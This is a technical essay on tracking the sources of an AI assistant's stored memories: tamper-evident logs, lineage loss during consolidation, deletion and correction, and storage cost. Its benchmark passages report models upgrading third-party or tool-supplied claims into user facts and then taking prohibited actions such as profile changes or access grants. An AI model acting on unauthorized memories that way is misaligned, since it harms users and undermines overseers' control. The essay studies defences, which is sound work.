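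A complete list is still of limited use if the company can quietly change it after a complaint. A *tamper-evident log* makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function H, which turns any text into a short digest, so that even a small edit produces a different digest. Let rᵢ be the i-th record, for example a memory with its sources and date, and let ‖ mean joining two texts together. The log computes

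h₁ = H(r₁), and hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ) for each later record.

Each digest depends on all the records before it. If the company changes record 2 from "the user has diabetes" to "the user may cook for someone with diabetes", h₂ and every later digest change. An auditor who saved h₁₀₀ before the edit can recompute the chain and see that something changed. If nobody outside the company has a copy, the company can hide the edit by recomputing all the digests. So the company has to hand over or publish the latest digest regularly, and auditors should compare their copies in case the company gives them different ones.

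Checking a simple chain means reading all the records, which would expose other people's memories. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing each record, then hashing the digests in pairs until one remains. With four records, the company can prove that record 3 is in the log by supplying the digest of record 4 and the combined digest of records 1 and 2. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with the supplied digests, and checks the final digest against the published one. A proof for one record among a million needs about 20 digests. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps detect wrongly issued website certificates, already works this way at a very large scale.

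Such a log protects a record only after it has been entered. It can't show that m1 and m2 are the real sources of claim A, or that the company logged every memory. To test whether the log is complete, auditors could send m1 and m2 from a hundred new accounts, wait for the background process to run, and ask the assistant for dinner ideas from each one. If some of the answers mention diabetes and the log contains no such memory, either the log is incomplete or the assistant made the guess again while answering. To help tell which, the auditors could delete both chats and ask again.

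## How much of the lineage survives summarization?

Tamper-evident logs let auditors detect changes that a company makes to a record after storing it. But memories also change in normal use, because the system merges and rewrites them, and every consolidation can damage the lineage. The new memory may lose its links to the sources, or keep links to so many that nobody could check them. It may also get the wrong source label, so that a guess by the assistant or a remark about the user's father is recorded as something the user said about themselves.

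### When the link disappears

Suppose the system has stored claim B, "the household needs diabetic-friendly meals", with links to the messages about low-sugar breakfasts (m1), the blood sugar meter (m2) and the father's diabetes (m3). It has also stored that the user cooks on weeknights. If the system later merges the two memories into "The user cooks diabetic-friendly dinners on weeknights" without copying the links, nobody can find out where "diabetic-friendly" came from.

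IBM researchers found this fault in their own software, which writes short lessons from an AI agent's past tasks and merges similar ones into guidelines (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*). Each guideline should record how many lessons it replaced. An early version of the merging step rebuilt the metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including this count and a tag that another team relied on. A separate bug counted a lesson twice whenever the model listed it twice in one merge, which made the guideline look better supported than it was.

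The software now checks that the guidelines' counts add up to the number of original lessons. If the model leaves a lesson out of a merge, the software carries it over unchanged. The lessons were about using apps, not about people, but the same bug could drop the links for a user's memories, and the same kind of test could catch it. The total would still be correct, though, if the model swapped two memories, attaching m4, the question about train times, to claim B and m2 to a memory about travel.

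The links that survive can also be incomplete. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that two pipelines had written from long conversations. They first compared each memory only with the passages its writer had cited, then added up to 12 passages that a keyword search found in the earlier conversation. The wider search found support for about 60% of the memories whose citations were inadequate. Between 17% and 21% of all memories remained unsupported. An auditor who rejected every memory with inadequate citations would therefore discard many that the conversation supports. If claim B had kept only its link to m1, for example, a search for "diabetic" could still find m3, as long as the system had kept the original message.

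### A thousand sources behind one claim

If each consolidation merges ten items and the new memory inherits all their sources, a memory has 10 sources after one round, 100 after two and 1,000 after three. In general, r rounds of merging k items can give one claim kʳ sources.

Overlap reduces this number, but often not by enough. If 1,000 links fall at random among a user's 2,000 messages, they cover about 2,000 × (1 − e^(−1000/2000)) ≈ 787 different messages. If the user has written only 500 messages, the same links cover about 432, or 86%, so the lineage hardly narrows the search even if it is accurate.

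An auditor who spent 20 seconds on each of 1,000 messages would need about five and a half hours to check one claim. Software could read the messages faster, but testing them one at a time would find no support for claim A, "the user has diabetes", because neither m1 nor m2 supports it alone. Testing every pair would take 499,500 judgments.

Auditing is easier if the system keeps the intermediate memories and the links between them instead of one flat list. The auditor can then read the ten items behind the claim, choose the relevant one, and read the ten behind that. If a single source matters, the auditor reads 30 items over three rounds instead of 1,000. Claim A has two sources, which could lie in different branches from the start, and the auditor would then read 50. This only works if each intermediate memory still shows some trace of the content the auditor is looking for.

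How fast the source sets grow depends on what the system merges. With one model, the IBM system turned 290 lessons into 191 guidelines. Of these, 144 each came from a single lesson, and the other 47 combined about three lessons each. At that rate, a claim would have about 30 sources after three rounds of merging, few enough for a person to read. But this system merges only near-duplicates. A background process that builds a general picture of a user has to combine memories about different things, so its source sets could grow much faster.

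### When a guess becomes the user's word

Claim A should have the label "assistant", since the system inferred it. Suppose a second memory, "The user's father has type 2 diabetes", has the label "user". If consolidation merges the two into "The user and their father have diabetes" and keeps the label "user", that label is correct for the father's diabetes but wrong for the user's. Even without claim A, repeated shortening could produce the same error by turning "cooks for a diabetic father" into "diabetes in the family" and then "has diabetes".

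*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term *memory drift* for a gradual departure from the truth. It proposes to estimate drift by converting the current memory and a trusted reference into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and measuring the distance between them. This measure would probably miss the error here, because a sentence about the father's diabetes and one about the user's are very close in topic.

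AuthMem-Bench, a benchmark that Zhan and colleagues published in August 2026, measures how often memories gain authority that their sources don't justify. It consists of 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. The conversations in each pair contain the same claim and differ only in who asserted it. In one pair, a user asks about a cancellation policy. In the authorized version, the user adds that their home city is the fictional Asterhaven. In the unauthorized version, the user mentions no city, but the tool that looks up the policy also returns a third party's report that the user lives there. Only the user's own statement should allow an assistant to change their profile.

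The pairs come from 50 base conversations, each combined with seven kinds of unwarranted upgrade. In one kind, an assistant's suggestion becomes the user's decision, and in another, a procedure from an outside document becomes a standing rule. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote memories from every conversation under seven prompts. Five of the prompts adapt the instructions of existing memory systems, such as Mem0 and Graphiti.

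Some unauthorized claims gained authority in 48 of the 49 combinations of prompt and model. The remaining combination stored no unauthorized claims. On average, the writers upgraded 17.8% of the unauthorized claims, stored 8.2% with the source's limits intact, and left out 74.0%. They therefore upgraded about two thirds of the unauthorized claims they stored. Third-party reports about the user were upgraded most often, with 39.1% becoming plain facts.

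The 17.8% average doesn't separate systems that preserve provenance from those that store few claims. GPT-5.5 upgraded only 5.2% of the claims, but it stored only 11.2%. Two of the prompts had almost the same overall upgrade rate, 16.4% and 16.0%, but different storage rates. With the first, which told the model not to add provenance metadata, the model upgraded 96% of the unauthorized claims it stored. With the second, adapted from LangMem, the model was told to add caveats to uncertain or reported information. It stored about twice as many of these claims and upgraded 47% of them.

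To measure upgrading separately from forgetting, Zhan and colleagues marked the claim in each conversation and told the writers to store it. The writers upgraded 55.8% of the unauthorized claims. When also told to preserve who had said something, how certain it was and whether the user had agreed, they upgraded 9.9%, while storing nearly as many claims as before. Under these fuller instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro upgraded only 0.6% of the claims, but GPT-5.4 mini still upgraded 29.7%.

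These rates may not match those of real products. The experiment ran adapted prompts in a single pass, not the products themselves, and the researchers had inserted the key claims into the conversations. The upgrade rates also depend on the verdicts of a model used as a judge. A second model gave a different verdict in 15% of 8,686 cases, a sample that deliberately included many difficult ones. A third model then judged the cases where the two differed, and using the majority verdict changed the average only from 17.8% to 18.0%. Errors by the judge are therefore unlikely to explain the result, unless all three models make the same mistakes.

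### Can a label stop an unauthorized action?

A wrong label does the most harm when an assistant acts on it. Zhan and colleagues gave models a memory and a task that depended on that memory, such as a profile change, and used software to check whether the model made the exact tool call. When the memory was a bare statement, the models took the prohibited action in 50.3% of unauthorized cases and the correct action in 49.4% of authorized ones. The memories were identical in both kinds of case, so the models could not tell them apart.

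Naming the source in the sentence, as in "a third-party report says", lowered the rate of unauthorized actions only to 40.5%. A separate label next to the bare statement lowered it to 5.8%, and using both lowered it to 2.7%. Success on authorized tasks was about 54% in all three conditions. GPT-5.4 mini again did worst, taking the prohibited action in 33.1% of cases when a bare statement was correctly labeled.

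Another method gave every memory the strictest label of any source in the conversation. Unauthorized actions fell to 5.1%, but so did success on authorized tasks, because the assistant did almost nothing. Very large source sets would have the same effect. If a claim has 1,000 sources, at least one is probably a tool result or a forwarded email, and the strictest label would block the claim.

The labels in these tests were correct by design. Zhan and colleagues also tested a full pipeline in which a second model read the original conversation, chose the message that best established each memory, and passed it to a program that assigned the label. Without labels, the assistant took 59 unauthorized actions in 350 cases, or 16.9%. With the predicted labels it took none, and task success barely changed, from 39.7% to 40.0%. Success was low partly because the writer failed to store the authorized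 claim in 94 of the 350 cases, which labels can't fix. In the remaining failures, the writer had stored the claim but the assistant didn't make the correct tool call. The estimate of zero unauthorized actions is also imprecise because the 350 cases come from only 50 base conversations. If only those count as independent, the true rate could be as high as 7%.

Inferred memories have a more serious problem. The labeling model had to choose one existing message as the source of each memory, and AuthMem-Bench labels anything from a user's message "Authorized". Claim A has no single source. If a background process wrote it, there is no assistant message to choose either, so the labeling model would probably choose m2, and the guess would get the same label as the user's own statement. A separate label for inferences, like the origin INFER in Agent Zero Memory, would avoid this.

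Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, is more pessimistic about labels. In ten constructed cases, someone mentioned that a colleague had been promoted to administrator. Both Mem0 and LangMem recorded this hearsay as fact every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did. An AI agent that controlled access to a system then acted on the memory. In a related test, an "unverified" tag reduced wrong decisions from 77% to 18% with one model but made no difference with two others.

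The two results can be reconciled. Kwon's tag only described the memory, whereas the prompt that Zhan and colleagues used also explained what each label allowed the assistant to do, and Kwon's models were older. When Kwon told the models not to trust the memory, they stopped wrongly granting access but also referred every legitimate request to a person. They could tell legitimate requests from illegitimate ones only when they had a second source, a staff directory that Kwon had made reliable. The phrase "rumor has it" reduced wrong decisions far more than "a user states". So a system should keep the original expression of doubt and also store a label, with clear rules for using it.

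### What happens after many rounds

AuthMem-Bench consolidates each conversation only once. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, give a simple model for repeated rounds. If a fact survives each reinterpretation with probability p, it survives k of them with probability pᵏ. At p = 0.95, about 60% of facts are still correct after ten rounds. They also cite a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality:

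I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X).

Here X is the original history, Z is the summary, A is the answer to some later question, and I measures how much one variable reveals about another. The summary can't reveal more about the answer than the history did. If the question is "Who said this?" and consolidation has removed the answer, rereading the summary won't restore it.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, July 2026) measured this kind of loss. A model read a long document in pieces, with twelve facts scattered through it. One version repeatedly replaced its working memory with a summary, while the other archived every piece and looked up the relevant one when it needed a fact. The summarizing version recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, doing worst when it summarized most often, and the archive version recalled about 95%. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is very small by current standards,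 and a better one would probably write better summaries. The test measured whether facts survived, not whether links to their sources did, but those links are of little use once the memory no longer contains the fact.

Larger models can have this problem too. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved a set of visual puzzles perfectly without any memory. It then wrote itself notes from the correct solutions, and with those notes it failed 46% of the same puzzles. Puzzle strategies aren't facts about people, but since the solutions were correct, the result suggests that consolidating them into notes caused the failures. In several other tests, agents that kept updating their notes improved briefly or levelled off and then got worse, sometimes performing worse than with no memory.

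*Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) reports a much milder decline over up to 20 rounds of consolidation on nine long conversations. The hallucination rate among synthesized memories did not grow (26.6% to 24.7%), while the retention of rare facts and the quality of answers fell by 12–13%. In the model of Petrov and colleagues, that fall corresponds to a p of about 0.993. The paper credits the stability partly to reversible decay, which fits the advantage that Colaco and Lahjouji found for reversible methods. Still, a hallucination rate of about a quarter is high. Another reassuring measure, the share of named things that appear in the source, has the same weakness as word overlap, and claim A would pass it.

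### A guarantee that the sources stay reachable

A system can guarantee that links survive any number of updates if it follows certain rules. *Remembering Through Change* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for MHG-Mem, a memory system for text and images published in October. MHG-Mem extracts facts from each round of conversation, then writes short histories of how something changed. It stores the links as *hyperedges*, which can connect more than two items.

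Let z be such a history, for example of what the household eats. Let F(z) be the set of facts it cites, ρ(f) the round of conversation that fact f came from, and R the archive of original rounds. The recorded sources of z are

Src(z) = {ρ(f) : f ∈ F(z)}.

The proposition assumes that every cited fact exists and has its source round in R, and that the hyperedge for z contains z and exactly the facts in F(z). Following the hyperedge and then ρ therefore leads to exactly the recorded sources. For example, if the history cites one fact from m1 and one from m3, the user gets back m1 and m3. Adding facts or replacing a history with a newly validated one keeps both assumptions true, so by induction the result holds after any number of such updates.

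The proof is short because its assumptions already contain most of the result. It doesn't require the facts to be true or the citations to be relevant. If the model cites a fact about train times to support a claim about the household's diet, the proposition still guarantees a working link to m4. The proposition also covers only recorded sources. MHG-Mem lets the model read recent messages from the same session when it extracts a fact, but links the fact only to the current round. If m1 and m2 were in one session, the model could use both to write claim A and leave a link only to m2. The proof also assumes that the archive never shrinks, so it doesn't cover cases where a user deletes a message.

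Even so, the guarantee is useful because software can check both assumptions after every update, and such a check would have caught the missing fields at IBM. MHG-Mem also avoids long chains. When new facts arrive, it regenerates the affected histories from the facts rather than the old histories, so every history stays two steps from its sources.

Tang and colleagues also tested the links by removing them, unlike the developers of the systems compared earlier. Adding links between histories and facts raised the average score on three benchmarks by 1.56 points. Preventing the model from opening the original conversations and images lowered that average by 3.44 points. A model judged the answers, and the questions didn't test whether a person could use the links to find an error.

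### Which remedies help at consolidation?

| Remedy | Missing link | Too many sources | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the source records | A search may find the source again | No direct help | A person can check who said it |
| Link each sentence separately | Helps if software checks that every sentence has a link | Narrows the set | Allows a different label for each sentence |
| Store labels outside the model's text | No help | No help | Prevents accidental changes |
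| Rewrite from sources, not summaries | The system can record fresh links each time | Stops growth from round to round | The model sees the original wording again |

Keeping the source records has to come first, because the other remedies involve either linking to them or rereading them. Keeping them takes up storage and creates a privacy risk, but without them a broken link cannot be repaired.

Linking each sentence to its own sources would prevent much of the growth in source sets. A summary of ten sentences may have 1,000 sources, but a sentence about diet needs only those that concern diet. However, a sentence can still combine two true facts into something false. Liu and Zhao give the example of a user who moved to Boston and has a new job, which a writer merges into the claim that the user moved *because of* the job. The three open models they tried as checkers accepted between 59%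 and 89% of unsupported memories. Giving the checkers more of the history didn't reliably help, so a model's approval is weak evidence that a merge was sound.

Labels are safer when ordinary software copies them from the old memories to the new one, because the model then can't rewrite them. But a merge can combine memories with different labels. Keeping the most trusted label would present the guess about the user as something the user said, while keeping the strictest may block use of the fact about the father. The simplest solution is not to merge memories with different labels. "The user's father has type 2 diabetes" and "The user may have diabetes" would then remain two memories, which is slightly untidy but much easier to correct.

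Rewriting from the sources prevents errors from passing from one summary to the next, although the model has to read more text each time. It doesn't by itself make the links to sources more specific, so the system should still extract facts from one message at a time and build each summary from the relevant facts. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* found that the same material can still produce quite different memories depending on the order and grouping of updates, so the system should record both.

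Rewriting the summary from the original messages could preserve the lineage and also prevent claim A, because a model that rereads all three messages together may never write it. A model that merges old summaries receives "the user has diabetes" as an established fact, and the message about the father seems only to add a second patient.

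## What happens to derived memories when a source is corrected or deleted?

The system has to be able to find the source of a bad memory. When the user deletes a message or says something that undermines an old conclusion, it also has to find every memory that depended on that message or conclusion and decide what to do with each one.

### Setting a message to zero

Suppose the user deletes m2, the question about the blood sugar meter. In the polynomials that databases use, this means replacing m2 with 0:

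A = m1·m2 → m1·0 = 0

B = m1·m2 + m3 → 0 + m3 = m3

Claim A, "the user has diabetes", disappears, but claim B, "the household needs diabetic-friendly meals", stays because m3, the message about the father's diabetes, still supports it. Claim C, the reminder about the user's own blood sugar, has the same polynomial as A, so it must be deleted too.

If the user deletes claim A but keeps both messages, m1·m2 does not become zero, so C would stay. The system can solve this by adding a variable g for the guess that leads from the messages to A. If it writes both A and C as g·m1·m2, setting g to 0 removes them and leaves B unchanged.

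For a database query, setting m2 to 0 is guaranteed to give the same result as rerunning the query without m2. For a memory system, this equivalence can only be tested. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) compared edited memories with memories rebuilt as if the deleted record had never existed, and the answers were identical in 77 of 96 conversation histories. Identical answers can still be wrong. In one history the right answer was 38, but the assistant said 37 with the original memory, the rebuilt one and the edited one.

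*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) presents DeLLM, a system that gives the model at most five relevant past messages for each reply and records which ones. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes every reply that had it in the prompt, then every reply based on those replies, and so on. Before deletion, two small OpenAI models correctly answered every question about a set of personal facts. When the user asked an ordinary assistant to forget a fact, it still answered at least 96% of the questions about it. With DeLLM, this fell to 2.5%, and answers about the other facts stayed correct.

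Ohrimenko also tried deleting every message that resembled the request. A loose threshold for resemblance reduced correct answers to 9% for the deleted facts, but also reduced them to 86% for the other facts. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required an even looser threshold, which left only 25.8% of answers about the other facts correct. Using links worked much better because a reply can reveal a fact without resembling it.

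Claim B's survival helps a user who wants suitable recipes, but not one who wants the assistant to forget that anyone in the household has diabetes. To set the whole polynomial to zero, that user has to delete m3 and either m1 or m2. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of deletion with 456 invented secrets in long conversations. Each secret had about 16 minimal sets of messages that revealed it without stating it. After the experimenters deleted the messages that stated a secret and everything derived from them, a model could still work out 85–99% of the secrets from the remaining evidence. Deleting three more well-chosen messages would, on average, have been enough to prevent this. But when a model chose ten messages to delete from a list of search results, 39–76% of the secrets remained recoverable, largely because the search had missed some of the evidence.

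### When a new message defeats an old inference

Now suppose the user deletes nothing and sends m3, which doesn't contradict A but removes the reason for believing it. No variable becomes zero, so A's polynomial is still m1·m2. The polynomial can't represent that A was a reasonable guess only while nothing else explained the meter.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) measures how well models notice when new information undermines an old memory without contradicting it outright. The benchmark has 400 scenarios. In a typical one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant should stop planning bike commutes. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the test questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

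When a change in one part of someone's life affected another, as with the broken leg, Gemini correctly answered 69% of direct questions about the old belief. But when a question assumed the old belief, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan, Gemini challenged the belief only 14% of the time. A user who has forgotten that the assistant holds a false memory is unlikely to ask about it directly.

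Some scenarios in STALE require a bold guess. In one, a user who lived in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat, and the assistant is expected to conclude that they no longer live there, although they could just be on holiday. An assistant that readily draws such conclusions would do well on STALE, but it would probably also write more memories like claim A.

### How a truth maintenance system handles the example

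Long before language models, AI researchers studied how to handle inferences that no longer hold. Jon Doyle's *truth maintenance system* (1979) stores the reasons for each belief and withdraws the belief when those reasons fail. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply the same idea to the memories of AI agents.

Doyle called each stored reason a *justification*. It has one list of beliefs that must be *in*, meaning that the system currently holds them, and another of beliefs that must be *out*, meaning that it doesn't. A belief is in if both conditions hold for at least one of its justifications. The polynomials have no out list. For the example, let F be the belief that someone else needs the meter.

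| Belief | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| A: the user has diabetes | m1, m2 | F |
| B: the household needs diabetic-friendly meals | m1, m2 | |
| B, by another route | m3 | |
| C: remind the user about their blood sugar | A | |
| F: someone else needs the meter | m3 | |

1. **m1 and m2 arrive.** The system has no reason to believe F, so F is out. A is therefore in, and so are B and C.
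2. **m3 arrives.** F is now in, which breaks A's only justification, so A goes out. The system rechecks everything that depends on A, and C goes out as well. B stays in and now has two justifications.
3. **The user deletes m3, perhaps to protect their father's privacy.** F goes out again, and A and C come back.

The last step is logically correct but would be terrible for the user, because deleting a true statement about their father brings back a false one about themselves. The system can prevent this by storing the user's denial as a separate source record and adding it to A's out list.

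Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system (1986) records the minimal sets of assumptions from which each belief follows. B has two such sets, {m1, m2} and {m3}, which are also its minimal witnesses. A has only {m1, m2, N}, where N is the assumption that nobody else needs the meter. When m3 arrives, the system records that m3 and N can't both hold. An auditor could then check what the assistant would believe if m3 were removed, without changing its memory.

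Someone has to write down F or N, and a model could do this when it writes the memory, for example "The user has diabetes, unless the meter is for someone else." *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) supports this approach for agents that use tools. Recording what each conclusion rested on was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and took 37% fewer checks in the main setting. But no model will list every exception. The meter could also be for a diabetic cat or a school project.

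The system also has to detect that m3 makes F true, and current systems often fail to do this. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. When the new message arrived, LightMem's search found the relevant old memory in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

Their own prototype, CUPMem, makes this judgment an explicit step. For each old memory that a new message might affect, a model decides whether to keep it, mark it stale, replace it or mark the matter as unknown. CUPMem also checks related areas of life, so when a user says they have moved, it reconsiders their commute. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model in both cases, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. "Unknown" would be the right status for A after m3 arrives, since the user hasn't said whether they have diabetes.

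### Overwrite, mark, retract or re-derive

Once a system has decided that A is wrong, it has four main options.

| Option | What happens to A | What happens to C | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | New text replaces it | Nothing | The system can't undo a mistaken correction |
| Mark as superseded | It stays in the store but no longer counts as current | Nothing, unless the system follows links | Old text can still turn up in searches |
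| Retract everything downstream | The system removes it | The system removes it | Useful memories disappear too |
| Queue for re-derivation | The system removes it | A model rechecks it against the remaining sources | More computation, and the model may repeat the error |

Overwriting does the most damage to the user's history. On the PACMI benchmark, a system that rewrote memories in place correctly answered 42% of questions about the past, while PACMI, which kept the old text, answered all of them correctly.

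Keeping the old text also makes it possible to undo a mistake. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a client whose budget is changed from $30,000 to $50,000 before the user says that $50,000 was an error. To restore the right figure, the system must still have the $30,000 and a record that the $50,000 replaced it. In a test of such retractions, Qin and Lu's system recovered the earlier value every time, but never did with retention switched off. Graphiti also keeps old facts, but it never recovered the earlier value because it has no operation for making an old fact current again. Storing only the original text and letting a model read it worked in 92–98% of cases, so the recorded replacement links added fairly little in this test.

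Qin and Lu also distinguish a *superseded* value, which used to be true, from a *contradicted* one, which was always wrong, like claim A. But a system can mark too much as superseded. When their system hid superseded messages from every search, its accuracy on counting questions such as "how many films have I watched" fell from 29.3% to 15.2%, because it treated each new film as a replacement for the last.

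Marking a memory as outdated doesn't fix the memories derived from it, so the system still has to follow the links between them. PACMI marks memories that the outdated one supports as "needs verification" and keeps plans based on those memories only as history. Without this cascade, it made 11 errors on 300 questions instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The test was too easy to show much, because each case had only six old memories and the model usually saw the new evidence anyway. The benchmark also supplied the links, which a real system would have to record itself.

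*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines retraction with re-derivation. The system first withdraws everything that depends on the changed source, then tries to rebuild it from the remaining material and puts back only what passes a check. On records of agents using tools, it could restore at most 24.6% of the repairable items after a deletion and 48.8% after a correction. Choosing repairs by their value and the work they required achieved over 90% of that with about 60% of the work. If the system repairs items before withdrawing them, the assistant can keep using C until the repair is finished.

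Existing memory systems do neither. Zhao and colleagues tested six, including Mem0 and Zep, and found that 69.8–94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent after a source changed.

A queue also has to keep track of failed repairs. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) proposes rechecking everything downstream of either a changed source or an earlier failed check. Otherwise, if the model was unavailable when the system tried to recheck a memory, the system might never try again.

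An assistant can still lack the corrected information after its stale memories are deleted. In *MemShift* (2026), software deleted the memories that Mem0 had drawn from an old version of a record, and Mem0 then read the new version. On one group of questions for which the stale memories were gone, Mem0 still answered only 25–31% correctly. Re-deriving a memory also requires the original material. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that a model could act on a correction in a later session while its memory still held the source, but this ability collapsed once compression had removed the source.

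### How a corrected claim comes back

Suppose the user deletes claim A in the settings but leaves messages m1 and m2 in the chat history. The next time a background process reads those messages, it can infer A and save it again. The user sees a deleted memory return, although the system has created a new one.

Ohrimenko shows something similar in real products. A user told ChatGPT a fact and then asked it to forget that fact, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. In Copilot, the user removed a fact from "Saved memories", and Copilot said it would not retain the fact. A later answer mentioned the fact anyway because it was still in the chat history.

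Old claims can also return through search, without anyone rewriting them. Qin and Lu describe a runner who first says that their best 5K time is 27:12 and months later mentions in passing that they beat "my PB of 25:50". The older message states the record more plainly, so a search for the runner's best time may rank that message higher. In an example from *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026), the top five search results were a correction and four records tied to the old answer, though the model still answered correctly.

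To block claim A, the system should store the user's correction, such as "I don't have diabetes, the meter is for my father", as a source record with the label "user". It should link the correction to m1 and m2, so that any process that rereads them also reads the correction. The system should also compare each new memory with the claims the user has rejected before storing it.

That comparison is difficult because A can return as "The user monitors their blood sugar". Qin and Lu's system has to recognize when two facts concern the same thing, and it mostly failed to do so on natural conversations. It filed 20,141 facts under 18,050 headings, so outdated values remained under slightly different names.

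The block should also apply to the inference from m1 and m2, not to the claim itself. If a doctor diagnoses the user with diabetes next year and the user tells the assistant, A will be true and the system should store it. A truth maintenance system handles this well because each justification has its own out list. The old denial would still block that inference, while the user's new statement would support A directly. The correction mentions a health condition, so a user who wants the whole subject removed has to delete the messages instead.

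### When links are missing or too broad

Zhao and colleagues removed some of the links at random to see how many affected items their system would miss.

| Links missing | Affected items still available |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

A missing link hides everything further down the chain, so small gaps have large effects. The figures are close to what one would expect if finding an item required about 19 intact links. The system would then miss about 17% of items with 1% of links missing (1 − 0.99¹⁹) and about 62% with 5% missing (1 − 0.95¹⁹). A user's memories may have shorter chains, but a system that loses links at every consolidation could easily lose more than 5% of them.

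Recording everything the model read as a source avoids missing any links but makes deletion too broad. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes an encryption scheme built on this principle. The key to each memory depends on the keys to all the text in the model's prompt when it wrote that memory. Destroying one memory's key therefore makes every memory it could have influenced unreadable, even in old backups, without the system having to search for them.

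If a memory has f source messages and the user deletes a random share p of all messages, the memory's chance of surviving is about (1 − p)ᶠ. With p = 1%, a memory with 100 sources has a 37% chance of surviving, and one with four sources has a 96% chance. The experimental results were close to this. Deleting 1% of the messages destroyed 73.0% of the memories when a model summarized whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it extracted facts from four messages at a time.

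Some of the lost memories still have support. If all three messages were in the prompt when the model wrote B, deleting m2 also deletes B, even though m3 still supports it. Re-derivation from the remaining messages can restore such memories. In the experiment with whole sessions, the answer score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the 1% deletion and returned to 27.9 after the model re-derived the lost memories.

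Ameur and colleagues also tried narrower links, which connected each memory only to the three pieces of text in the prompt that resembled it most. This destroyed far fewer memories but missed some real dependencies. To test the links, they planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in the conversations and then deleted the messages that contained them. The surviving session-based memories still revealed the subject of 13 secrets with the narrow links and none with the complete links. With four-message windows, no trace of the secrets survived under either kind of link. Keeping the model's input small therefore helps more than guessing afterwards which parts of a large input mattered, except for claims such as A that combine distant messages.

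## What does keeping the lineage cost in storage and computing?

A company that keeps lineages pays to store the links and the source records they lead to. It also pays for any extra model calls when the system writes a memory, and for further work when someone reads or audits a memory. The links take up very little space, but the model calls can cost thousands of times more than storing them, depending on how much of the lineage the company computes in advance.

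### Links and the messages behind them

Allowing 32 bytes for each link leaves room for a hash digest, which lets an auditor check that nobody has changed the message, though a message number alone could serve as the link. A user with 1,000 memories and ten sources for each needs 1,000 × 10 × 32 = 320,000 bytes, or 320 kilobytes, so a billion such users need 320 terabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing these links costs about $6,400 a month, before backups.

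The result depends mostly on the number of sources. The last column of this table compares the size of the links with the size of the text of a user's conversations. It assumes 8 megabytes of text, which is two million tokens (about 2,700 a day for two years) at four bytes each.

| Sources per memory | Links for one user | Links for a billion users | Compared with the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
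| 2 | 64 KB | 64 TB | 0.8% |
| 10 | 320 KB | 320 TB | 4% |
| 100 | 3.2 MB | 3.2 PB | 40% |
| 1,000 | 32 MB | 32 PB | 400% |

Repeated consolidation can produce the 1,000 sources in the last row, and the links then take up four times the space of the messages. The links would still cost less than a tenth of a cent per user per month.

Systems that search by meaning already store an embedding for each memory, which takes more space than the links to its sources. A common embedding size is 1,536 numbers, or about 6 kilobytes, so 1,000 memories need about 6 megabytes of embeddings. That is 19 times the space their links take if each memory has ten sources.

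The source records take up more space than the links in most rows of the table, but assistants usually keep chat histories anyway so that users can reopen old chats. Lineage requires extra space for source records only when the company would otherwise have deleted them, and then the privacy risk matters more than the disk space. Compression can save space without losing the original wording. *Hippocampus* (2026) describes a memory system that stores conversations in compressed form and reconstructs the exact text of a passage when a search finds it.

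### When provenance is larger than the data

Provenance can take up much more space than the data it describes if every item stores its full history. *Efficient provenance storage* (Chapman, Jagadish and Ramanan, 2008) describes MiMI, a database of protein interactions with 270 megabytes of data and about 6 gigabytes of provenance. Much of that provenance was repetition, and the paper's methods reduced the provenance in the collections studied by up to a factor of 20.

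One of these methods, *factorization*, finds parts of the history that several items share and stores them once. Memories share a lot of history because one run of a background process can write many of them. If a run reads 200 messages and writes 20 memories, recording the full exposure separately for each memory takes 20 × 200 × 32 = 128,000 bytes. Storing the exposure once and linking each memory to it takes about 7,000 bytes and loses no information.

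Another method is *inheritance*, in which an item takes its provenance from a parent record unless it has its own. A chat could store the date and the source label "user" once for all the messages the user typed. Pasted text, such as a job description, would need its own label.

A system can also save space by storing only direct links. For example, three rounds of consolidation that merge items in groups of ten turn 1,000 messages into 100 memories, then 10, then one. The system stores 3,000 links if every memory lists all its original messages, but 1,110 if each lists only the ten items it was merged from. Finding the original messages then means following up to three links in a row.

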